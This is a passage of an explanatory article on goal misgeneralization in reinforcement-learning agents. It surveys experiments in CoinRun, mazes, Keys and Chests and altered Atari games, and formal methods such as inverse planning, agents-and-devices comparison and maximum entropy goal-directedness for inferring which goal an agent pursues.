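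Moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, even though running to the right still earned full reward in the other 98%. Moving the coin in more levels reduced misgeneralization further. This result is encouraging for designers who know which feature to vary. Procgen already varied the layout of every level, but this had not helped because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

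### Mazes, keys and chests

The mouse that heads for the upper right corner fits the second row of the table above, since it still finds its way through new mazes. Langosco and colleagues also varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner during training. The larger the region, the better the mouse got at finding cheese anywhere in the maze.

In the maze with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both objects were placed at random, so position couldn't favour either goal. The agent preferred the gem 89% of the time over 102 runs, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, a small capability failure. In the other runs, it reached one of the objects without difficulty, so a lack of skill doesn't explain its preference.

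In another game, Keys and Chests, collecting keys was a proxy that never perfectly matched the reward. The agent moves through a maze, picking up keys, and earns a reward only when it uses a key to open a chest. Each chest takes one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the ratio, so half the keys were useless.

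The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This gained it nothing, and the delay reduced its return because later rewards count for less. The paper describes the agent's behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. One likely reason is that keys were available at many points in an episode, so collecting them guided learning more often than the reward itself did.

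The game displays the keys that the agent already holds in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while chests remained unopened. This behavior combines a wrong goal with a lost skill. Going after the displayed keys is good evidence that keys attract the agent, but failing to tell them from real keys is a perceptual error. The agent had probably seen few spare keys in training, when chests were plentiful and it could use each key soon after finding it.

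### An actor and a critic with different proxies

All these agents learned by an actor-critic method, which trains an actor and a critic together. The actor chooses the moves. The critic estimates from the same screen how much reward is still to come, and training uses these estimates to judge whether the actor's moves turned out better or worse than expected. Someone with access to the critic might try to infer the agent's goal from it.

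Langosco and colleagues tested what affected the CoinRun critic's value estimates by giving it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which parts of the screen affected the estimates. The wall at the end stood out at least as much as the coin, although they note that such maps are hard to interpret.

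The actor might also have been heading for this wall, so the researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. An agent with the wall as its goal should have stopped there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. The critic's value estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been in training, and fell after the agent went through. The actor's proxy was therefore closer to "move right" and the critic's to "be at the wall".

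The agent passed through the wall in all 114 cases. This is unlikely to be chance, since an agent that stopped at the wall more than about 2.6% of the time would probably have done so at least once. What the result means is less certain. Every successful training episode ended beside the wall, so the agent had no experience of what to do once it was there. An agent whose goal was only to reach the wall would already have succeeded before it passed through. A stricter test would put the wall behind the starting point, so that "move right" and "reach the wall" require opposite moves from the first step.

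The result is still a good reason not to assume that the critic's value estimates show what the agent pursues. Here, an evaluator relying on them would have predicted that the agent stays at the wall. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pursue a proxy even if its critic had learned to value the intended goal.

### How rare the telling levels can be

The improvement with 2% of levels raises the question of how many such levels training needs. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a formal account of the problem. Let R be the true goal, R̃ the proxy goal, and V^R(π; θ) the total discounted reward that policy π can expect in level θ under R. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

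argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ).

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. The two definitions treat the goals differently because they are meant to identify whether training in a level can penalise an agent for pursuing the proxy.

For a mouse with the proxy "go to the top left corner", a maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing. A maze with the cheese walled off somewhere else is also non-distinguishing, because no policy can earn any reward there. A maze where walls cut off the corner but leave the cheese within reach is distinguishing, because every policy scores equally badly on the proxy, including those that avoid the cheese.

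Suppose a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing, and that the C-distinguishing share in deployment is larger, β. Ordinary training optimises average return over the training levels, but in practice it gets only within some distance ε of the best possible average. For returns scaled between 0 and 1, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy within this distance is, in deployment, optimal for the proxy but more than βC short of optimal for the true goal.

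The theorem holds because a policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, a corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 on average, and training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce it. If every maze in deployment is distinguishing with C = 0.5, this mouse falls more than 0.5 short of the optimum. The theorem proves only that this outcome is possible. Its likelihood also depends on what the network learns most easily.

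Their alternative is to train against an adversary that chooses the levels. For each policy, the adversary picks the mixture of levels with the highest expected regret (the return lost by not acting optimally). Training looks for the policy that keeps this maximum as low as possible, an objective called minimax expected regret. If a mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep moving the cheese away from the corner until ignoring it leads to high regret.

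Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels there. The adversary could have chosen that mixture, so the policy's regret in deployment can't exceed its maximum regret under the adversary. The guarantee covers only levels available to the adversary and assumes that the policy can observe the whole level. It becomes weaker if part of the level is hidden.

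#### Three grid worlds

They compared the two approaches in three small worlds. In "cheese in the corner", a mouse moves through a 13 × 13 maze to find cheese, and the proxy is the top left corner. In "cheese on a dish", the proxy is a dish that usually holds the cheese. The third world is a version of Keys and Chests with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% as reference points. They then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

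Ordinary training, which drew levels at random from a fixed mixture (domain randomisation), produced goal misgeneralization in "cheese in the corner" and Keys and Chests until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In "cheese on a dish", 1% was enough to prevent it. Together with the 2% in CoinRun, these figures suggest that no single share is safe in every environment. A developer's assurance that training included some distinguishing levels is therefore weak evidence that an agent has the intended goal.

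The failing agents earned high returns on non-distinguishing levels, so they had not lost the ability to navigate. On distinguishing levels, they scored well on the proxy goal and badly on the true goal. Some test levels were impossible to solve, so the right standard of comparison was the score of agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels, which was below the theoretical maximum.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods for minimax regret. One stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and repeatedly trains the agent on them. The other, called ACCEL, also randomly edits these levels to produce similar ones. Both need an estimate of the best possible return in a level. The team tried using the highest return the agent had achieved there, and also the exact value, which a program can calculate in small mazes.

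In "cheese in the corner", every regret-based method avoided goal misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with even fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero, down to 1 level in 100,000. In the main experiments, edits couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so the adversary couldn't find any distinguishing levels when the share was zero. When edits could make that change, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even at a share of zero.

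ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. High returns are hard to achieve by chance when chests are rare, so the best recorded return was too low and the agent's regret was underestimated. The adversary then neglected the levels the agent needed. The method also relies on the reward being correct in unusual levels, which designers may not have considered when they wrote the reward function.

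One of their tests shows that an agent can fail to fully learn either goal. They put the cheese in each of 122 positions in a single maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point the same. Agents trained with better methods, or with more distinguishing levels, found the cheese in more of the positions. An evaluator who tried only two or three positions could easily have described an intermediate agent as seeking the cheese, or as seeking the corner.

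### Altered Atari games

In mazes and CoinRun, an agent with the wrong goal ends up somewhere recognisable. Failures in Atari games are harder to diagnose because researchers usually record only the score, which falls whether the agent has the wrong goal or has lost a skill.

The best-known case is a Pong agent from *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024), which built agents whose decisions are readable as a tree of simple comparisons between objects. The tree showed that the Pong agent moved according to the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a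 more reliable cue.

They then hid the opponent from view while it kept playing. Their own agent and standard deep networks, which work directly from the screen image, all fell to the level of random play. When they retrained their agent without the opponent in its list of objects, it played well in both versions of the game, so the ball alone provides enough information to play Pong.

Blüml and colleagues later tested agents trained with six standard learning algorithms against the opponent that stands still while the ball approaches the agent. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. Agents trained with five of the algorithms scored between 5 and 20 in the original game but between −13 and −18 against this opponent. Agents trained with the sixth, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6, which is within the margin of error, so they apparently relied much less on the opponent.

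In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) provide some of the comparisons needed to interpret such drops. They took agents trained on the original games with PPO, a common method, and tested them on altered versions. They also trained new agents on the altered versions. The table gives average scores on five of the games for these agents, a few human players and random play.

| Game and change | PPO trained on the original: original, then altered | PPO trained on the altered game | People: original, then altered | Random play, altered |
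|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | 16.0, then −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7, then −12.2 | −20.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312, then 456 | 2,228 | 4,592, then 6,149 | 135 |
| Boxing, player can use only one arm | 90.9, then 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6, then −12.8 | −10.8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838, then 0 | 0 | 2,344, then 12,200 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480, then 0 | 0 | 7,320, then 50,000 | 0 |

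In Pong, new agents scored as well on the altered game as the original agents had on the original, so the change hadn't made the game harder to master. The original agents still played the altered game clearly better than random play, and about as well as the human players. In Ms. Pac-Man, the drop looks like a capability failure. The task is the same in the new maze, and Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents had memorised a pattern of movement rather than learning to navigate.

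The zeros for Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are poor evidence of a lost skill. Agents trained on the altered versions also scored zero, presumably because they never got far enough to earn a first reward. People climbed safely to the top once the dangers were gone, but the original agents had never learned to do that.

#### Kangaroo and its reward

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Punching the monkeys that attack her earns more points in total than the climb, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. This behavior has a different cause from that of the mouse that goes to the corner, though the two may look similar. The mouse earned low reward in its new mazes, while the kangaroo agent earns high reward because its designers mistakenly used a reward function that didn't match the intended goal.

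Delfosse and colleagues corrected this by adding a reward based on the distance between the kangaroo and the joey, after which their agents completed the level. If an evaluator removes the monkeys instead, an agent that was pursuing them has nothing left to pursue. A score of zero could then result from a misspecified reward, a wrong goal or an inability to climb.

#### What easier games leave open

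Blüml and colleagues argue that a drop in an agent's performance on a simplified game shows that the agent is misaligned, because the game has become no harder. Their comparison with people supports the claim that the game is no harder, but less firmly than it appears to. Each participant practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the altered version for 15. People therefore had more practice when they played the altered version than when they played the original, and they could keep learning as they played, which a frozen policy can't do.

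A game that is easier for people may also be unfamiliar to the agent in ways unrelated to its goal. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road full of traffic. When Blüml and colleagues stopped all the cars, agents trained by an algorithm called MDQN fell from 34 points to less than 1. In another version that stopped the cars at the edge, the same agents scored 40. They were evidently still trying to cross the road, so they probably failed in the first version because they lacked the skill. Agents trained by two other algorithms, C51 and PPO, showed the same pattern.

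An even smaller change had a large effect in Space Invaders. Moving the player's shields one pixel to the right, which people often don't notice, reduced the typical score of DQN agents from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them three pixels reduced it to 475. It's hard to think of a goal that would call for such different play after a one-pixel shift, so dependence on exact positions seems a much better explanation.

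A change to the environment can also disrupt an agent's perception. In Boxing, turning the player's boxer red reduced image-based agents' scores from between 77 and 99 to between −1 and −7. Colour changes had little effect on agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. This suggests that the image-based agents could no longer recognise one of the boxers, which would explain the drop without assuming that they had been pursuing a different goal.

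Blüml and colleagues adjust for random play by subtracting its score from the agent's score in each version of a game. They then divide the change in this advantage by the agent's original advantage. If random play scores about −20 in both versions of Pong, a PPO agent that goes from 18 to −15 has lost (38 − 5)/38, or about 87%, of its advantage. This is a fair measure of how much performance has fallen, but it combines every aspect of play into one score, so it can't show what the agent was doing instead.

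### Whether a wrong cue is a wrong goal

Researchers disagree about what to call the Pong agent's problem. Delfosse and colleagues use "goal misgeneralization" for shortcut learning in reinforcement learning generally, and give Pong and CoinRun as examples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization similar to shortcut learning, but say it concerns shortcuts in the reward function that an agent seems to pursue rather than in its policy.

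The Pong agent's goal may be to keep its paddle level with the opponent's, or it may be trying to return the ball and using the opponent to judge where the ball is. In the second case, a misleading cue could make it miss the ball even though its goal is to return it, just as a stopped station clock can make someone miss a train they wanted to catch.

The altered games don't show whether the agent wants to match the opponent or uses it as a clue about the ball. If the opponent is hidden, either agent loses the information it needs to place its paddle. If the opponent stands still, both should hold their paddles at its height while the ball goes past. For a frozen policy that barely responds to the ball, the two descriptions may predict the same moves in every possible game. The corridor agent that wants the coin but can only head right presents the same problem.

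An evaluator can still test how well the agent matches its opponent's movements by taking control of the opponent's paddle, moving it in patterns unrelated to the ball, and measuring how closely the agent follows. If the agent follows closely from any starting position, it has kept its skills and is pursuing a recognisable proxy goal, so the case meets Langosco and colleagues' definition. If its movements become erratic once the ball and the opponent's paddle separate, "capability failure" is the better description. The agent would lose points in both cases, so the evaluator has to record the distance between the paddles as well as the score.

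I would not call reliance on a wrong cue a wrong goal without evidence of this kind.

The distinction affects how to repair an agent. In Pong, removing the opponent from the agent's inputs fixed the problem without changing the reward. That would not help a Kangaroo agent that punches monkeys because the game gives points for it. In CoinRun, it was enough to add some training levels with the coin in a different place, without changing the reward or restricting what the agent saw.

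## Scoring how well each candidate goal predicts the behaviour

Counting how often an agent reaches a coin or a corner uses only the end of each run. An evaluator can also use the moves along the way, by calculating how probable each move would be if the agent were pursuing a given goal. This is especially useful in games like Pong, where no place on the screen marks success. But almost any goal predicts some moves correctly, so the evaluator needs something to compare each goal with.

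### Turning moves into probabilities

The psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed a method of this kind in *Action understanding as inverse planning* to explain how people understand one another. They suggest that people expect others to plan approximately rationally to achieve their goals, given their beliefs about the world. An observer who can predict what someone with a given goal would do can then reason backwards from the actions to the goal, which is called inverse planning. It applies Bayes' rule to a list of goals, as the corridor calculation did when it gave odds of 81 to 1 for "right end" over "coin". To calculate the probability of the actions under each goal, the observer plans a route to it and allows for mistakes, for example with the soft-optimal model.

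The inferred goal also gives a forecast. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, used this approach to predict what an agent would do in a new situation or under new constraints. To forecast an action a in a new environment e′, the observer averages the predictions of all the goals g, weighted by their current probabilities:

P(a | e′, actions so far) = Σ_g P(a | g, e′) · P(g | actions so far).

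While the coin stays in cell 5 of the corridor, the goals "coin" and "right end" remain equally likely. If the coin is in cell 1, the forecast probability that the agent's first step is to the right is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. After one test run in which the agent takes two steps right, the forecast rises to 0.89. The evaluator can check this figure against new runs.

According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, inverse planning models can closely match the way people infer each other's beliefs and preferences. That is good evidence about human observers, but a trained network may not plan the way people expect.

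Comparing goals only with each other can also be misleading, because their probabilities add up to 1 even if all of them predict badly. Suppose an agent in the corridor moves at random, with the coin in cell 1. In ten runs of two steps, it might go right twice in three runs, left twice in two, and once each way in the other five. The runs with one step each way favour neither goal, and the extra run to the right gives odds of 81 to 1 for "right end". The evaluator would be almost 99% confident in a goal that the agent doesn't have, even though random movement predicts these ten runs about 3,000 times better than "right end" does.

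### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from behaviour alone, the probability of each of two descriptions of a system: a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or an agent, which optimises some function. The rule "turn left at a wall" describes a device, and the goal "reach this square" describes an agent. These descriptions correspond roughly to Dennett's physical and intentional stances.

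Langosco and colleagues use this comparison in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. For a run τ, they average over many possible reward functions R and many possible devices d:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d).

Each η gives the prior probability of a reward function or a device, and the two averages are the agent mixture and the device mixture. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and its runs are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture.

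The researchers tested this in a grid of 20 × 20 squares. The candidate goals were every accessible square and the intended target, which could move between runs. At each step, an agent moves towards its goal, except that with probability ε it moves at random. A device responds only to the kind of square it faces (empty, wall, start or goal) and has a fixed move for each kind, with the same sort of random error. The researchers averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1 rather than picking one.

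They then wrote programs to generate four types of run. The results are negative logarithms of probabilities, so lower figures mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| Type of run | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the target in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the target has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
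| Knows one route and moves at random elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The agent mixture makes the misgeneralizing runs about eight million times more probable than the device mixture does. For the incapable policy's runs, the device mixture gives the higher probability, by a factor of about 14. The comparison therefore distinguishes a wrong goal from a lost skill without requiring the evaluator to choose in advance which proxy target to count. It shows only that some goal fits, so the evaluator still needs the probabilities of the individual goals to find out which one.

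This was an easy test because the misgeneralizing policy took the shortest path, while the incapable one wandered at random for up to 50 steps unless it came across the route it could follow. A trained network that has lost some of its skills will often behave somewhere between the two.

The choice of devices also matters. With the same priors, suppose an agent walks 15 steps to the right across open floor and ends at the wall. The goal "go to that square" and the device "go right when the way is clear" both predict every step. But the square is one of about 400 possible goals, while a quarter of all possible devices go right when they face an empty square, so the device explanation is favoured by about 100 to 1. If the agent reaches the same square along a passage with a bend halfway, a device of this kind gets nearly half of the moves wrong, and the goal is favoured by tens of thousands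 to one. An evaluator should therefore start the agent in several places from which it has to make different moves to reach the same square.

Langosco and colleagues accept that their definition is hard to apply outside small examples, because a useful prior over goals is difficult to choose and the sums soon become too large to compute. They add that systems of several agents don't fit naturally into either category.

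### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how much better one can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) and express the goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome.

To calculate MEG, one first considers every average utility that a policy could achieve, from the worst to the best. For each of these levels, one finds the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible. This gives a set of models of an agent that pursues U, one for each degree of competence. MEG is the score of whichever model best predicts the real policy π, minus the score of random guessing:

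MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π[Σ_D (log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|))].

D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the agent makes it, |D| is the number of options, and π′ ranges over the set of models. In a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the models are the soft-optimal policies for U, so finding the best one only requires finding the best β.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese on the left or right with equal probability. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which takes a β of ln 2. Its average log-probability is

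0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50,

while random guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

These scores measure evidence. A score of 0.69 means that each run doubles the odds that the mouse is pursuing the cheese rather than moving at random. With a score of 0.19, each run multiplies the odds by about 1.2 on average, so after 20 runs they would typically be around 47 to 1. Larger problems involve more decisions and allow higher scores, so an evaluator should compare the scores of different goals only in the same environment.

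#### Finding the best value of β

The algorithm starts with a guess for β and works backwards from the last decision to calculate the soft-optimal policy. It then compares the average utility of the real policy with that of the model. It raises β if the real policy does better and lowers β if the real policy does worse. The prediction score has only one peak as β varies, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum below the best score.

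The mouse's real average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A model with β = 0 moves at random and averages 0, so β should rise. Raising β by the whole difference, to 0.6, brings the model's average to 0.54. The next step raises β to about 0.66 and the average to 0.58, and β gradually approaches ln 2, or about 0.69. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, β grows without limit while the score approaches 0.69.

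The calculation requires the ability to run different policies in the environment, so a recording of the agent is not enough. A complete causal model of the environment is unnecessary.

#### Why doubling a goal doesn't change its score

Doubling a utility function and halving β leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged, as it does for rewards in IRL. MEG searches over every β, so it gives the original and doubled functions the same score. Adding a constant to the utility of every outcome also leaves the score unchanged.

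If an evaluator fixed β at 1 and used utility functions directly in the soft-optimal formula, as researchers often do in deep-learning versions of maximum-entropy IRL, doubling the utility would change the score. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log-probability would rise from −0.13 to −0.018, making the mouse seem more goal-directed even though its behaviour was the same. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, it would fall from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than random guessing. This low score would reflect an assumption about the mouse's competence rather than a problem with the candidate goal.

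Maximum-entropy IRL fits a single policy to the agent's average feature values, and the utility function it produces can only be a weighted sum of the chosen features. MEG takes any utility function and fits a family of policies to it, each constrained only by its average utility. It can therefore score a goal that isn't a weighted sum of listed features, such as one in which a key has value only until the door is open.

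#### When the goal is unknown

An evaluator may suspect that an agent is trying to affect a variable without knowing which outcome it wants. MacDermott and colleagues therefore also define MEG for a set of target variables, as the highest score of any utility function over those variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three cases to consider: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or is indifferent. For larger sets, they use a neural network as the utility function and adjust the network and β together. This search can stop at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score.

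An agent always scores zero for a variable it can't influence. For example, if it can't move the coin, it has no measurable goal about where the coin is. This agrees with the result that no number of experts can reveal preferences about such variables.

Another of their theorems concerns proxy goals. If an agent's decisions affect a target only through an intermediate variable, and have no other statistical link with the target once that variable is known, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. For example, when the coin never moves, the agent's position determines whether it gets the coin, so the agent must score at least as high for "position" as for "coin". If the coin's location varies at random and the agent can see it, that location provides another link between the agent's moves and whether it gets the coin. The theorem then no longer applies,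 and "coin" can outscore "position".

### An agent that always goes right

Suppose an agent has to choose once between left and right, and always goes right. The evaluator scores two goals. "Coin" gives +1 for getting the coin and −1 for missing it, and "right" gives +1 for ending up on the right and −1 for the left.

If the coin is always on the right, both goals predict every move and score 0.69. If the evaluator instead places the coin on either side at random, "right" still predicts every move and scores 0.69. "Coin" now predicts the wrong move half the time, so any positive β would make its predictions worse than guessing. The best fit is therefore β = 0, which gives a score of zero.

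The table adds two other agents. One always goes to the coin. The other always goes to the coin when it is on the right, but only 30% of the time when it is on the left.

| Agent | Coin always on the right: "coin", "right" | Coin on a random side: "coin", "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 0.69, 0.69 | 0, 0.69 |
| Always goes to the coin | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.69, 0 |
| Sometimes goes left for the coin | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.05, 0.27 |

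All three look the same until the coin moves. For the mixed agent, "right" predicts better than "coin" by about 0.22 per run, so 20 runs should give odds of around 90 to 1 in favour of "right". But "right" is an incomplete description. A utility function that values both the right side and the coin, but the right side slightly more, can score up to 0.39. The CoinRun agent may be a weaker case of this, since it missed the moved coin a little less often than a policy that couldn't see it. An evaluator should therefore try combinations of goals when the best single goal leaves much of the behaviour unexplained.

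A motor that only turns one way would also score 0.69 for "right", so a high score doesn't mean that the agent has a goal in any richer sense. MEG compares "right" with random choice, whereas the agents-and-devices method compares it with fixed rules and might well favour a rule. The difference doesn't matter for forecasting which way the agent will go in this room.

### Experiments in CliffWorld

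MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, the wind has a 30% chance of pushing it an extra square upwards. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

They first took an optimal policy and made it choose randomly with probability ε. Its scores fell as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.9, as they should when behaviour becomes more random. Its score for the environment's reward went from 2.4 to 0.20 and then 0.008, and the best score that the algorithm found for any utility function over positions went from 26.1 to 2.9 and then 0.091.

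The large gap between the two scores at ε = 0.1 is more surprising, since the agent was still pursuing the environment's reward most of the time. This is probably because the agent was as likely to act randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas a soft-optimal agent makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than those that lose little. The model can only account for mistakes beside the cliff with a low β, which makes it predict the rest of the route badly. A low score for the intended goal may therefore mean that the agent's mistakes don't follow the pattern assumed in the model.

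In the other experiment, they enlarged the goal region to between one and four squares and scored an optimal policy for each size.

| Size of goal region | Score for the reward used | Highest score found for any utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Larger goal regions mostly gave lower scores for the environment's reward, even though every policy in the experiment was optimal. Many policies do fairly well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. If almost any route ends in the goal, reaching it does little to distinguish an agent from one that moves at random.

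However, the agents consistently went to the nearest goal squares rather than using the whole region. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts their routes more precisely, because fewer policies would do well on it. The policy can therefore score higher for this narrower goal than for the one it was made to pursue.

A robot told to reach any charging point may always go to the nearest one. "This charging point" would then predict its behaviour better than "any charging point" in the environment tested, even though the robot would accept any of them. An evaluator could wrongly conclude from the scores that the robot has lost the goal its designers gave it. Blocking the nearest charging point, or starting the robot beside another, would distinguish the two goals.

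With a single goal square, the search over all utility functions scored 34.3, lower than the 37.8 scored by the reward itself. If the neural network could represent that reward, a perfect search would have scored at least 37.8. The search therefore probably stopped too early.

### What else affects the score

The score depends heavily on which variables the evaluator measures, and also on how detailed the measurements are. If the agent is trying to avoid enemies on the way, a score based only on its final position may be misleadingly low. Recording only whether the agent reached the right half of a maze could hide a preference for one particular square, but recording every square lets a flexible utility function fit details that have nothing to do with a goal.

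The score also depends on which situations the agent meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend their time in different parts of the environment and so get very different scores. For the same reason, a proxy can score perfectly in the training distribution. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG under interventions could separate real goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work. The example with the randomly placed coin does this on a very small scale. For realistic tests, an evaluator would have to decide how often each intervention should occur, because a rare one would barely affect the average score.

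The basic measure also doesn't distinguish between seeking something and avoiding it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for "cheese", because a model with a very negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. That score is reasonable if the question is whether the outcome was an accident, but it doesn't show that the mouse wants the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues propose an optional correction that makes the score negative if the agent gets less utility than a random policy would. An evaluator can also report whether the best β was positive.

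Computation also limits the method, because the algorithm recalculates the soft-optimal policy at each step. This is quick in a grid of 40 squares but may be infeasible for a video game played from images. Approximations are possible, but they make a low score harder to interpret, because the search may have missed a goal that predicts well.

A single value of β can't represent an agent that is skilled at some things and very bad at others. An agent that wants the coin but can only move right looks indifferent to a coin on the left. Everitt and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure for language models that accounts for what the agent can do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that they found this measure differed measurably from performance. An evaluator could test a maze agent's skills separately, for instance by checking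 whether it ever turns left when something other than the coin requires it.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to scoring single agents and would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. Their approach might suit a group of robots, but it is less useful for comparing two specific goals for one frozen policy.

### Policies that suit many rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to avoid the cost of examining every possible goal. They consider how much more often a policy would turn up if someone chose a goal at random and optimised it than if someone chose the policy itself at random. Their basic measure is

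G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

Consider two cells, A and B, where an agent in either cell can stay or switch. There are four possible policies, so a random choice picks each with probability 1/4. If each cell is instead assigned a random reward, the optimal policy is to go to the cell with the higher reward and stay there. "Always end up in A" and "always end up in B" are each optimal half the time, so both have G = 0.5/0.25 = 2. Switching forever and staying wherever one starts are never optimal, so both have G = 0.

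Larger problems have too many rewards and policies to list, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy probability p of having come from a random reward, Bayes' rule gives G = p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives G = 4. Xu and Rivera also use sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere. They expect these to produce policies that look further ahead, and treat sparseness as a rough substitute for simplicity. This gives further versions of the measure, such as one that compares policies for sparse rewards with policies for dense ones.

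They tested the idea in 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions, where the agent could always stay put. The most useful feature for distinguishing optimal policies for sparse rewards from random policies was how often the policy stayed in the same state. The next most useful was how many other states it could reach directly. Policies that stayed put less and kept more options open received higher ratings. A neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method. In environments with less structure, optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possibilities and were harder to recognise.

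Xu and Rivera next used Taxi, a small game in which a taxi has to collect a passenger and drop them off. They trained 50 policies with rewards in every state and 50 with rewards in only 1% of states, and their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. They then changed about 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, which should have made it look less goal-directed, but the classifiers' rating barely changed. They also swapped actions in pairs throughout the altered policies, while ensuring that the taxi still stayed put wherever it had before, and the rating again stayed the same.

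They take this as evidence that the classifiers were measuring how often the taxi stayed still, and describe the Taxi results as inconclusive. A policy that gets stuck in loops should not get the same rating as one that delivers the passenger. The classifiers had themselves learned a shortcut, which further tests on the kinds of policy they were trained on would not have revealed.

Even a perfect version of this measure would not identify an agent's goal. A policy that goes to the coin and one that goes to the right end are each optimal for some simple reward, so both could score highly. MEG is much more useful for choosing between the two goals because it scores each one separately.

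### Learning to predict agents from examples

An evaluator can also train a network to predict agents directly, without writing down how each goal leads to moves. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network called ToMnet on a population of agents. Its weights store what the agents have in common. For each new agent, ToMnet turns a few past runs into a short list of numbers that represents the agent's character, and uses the list to predict what the agent will do next.

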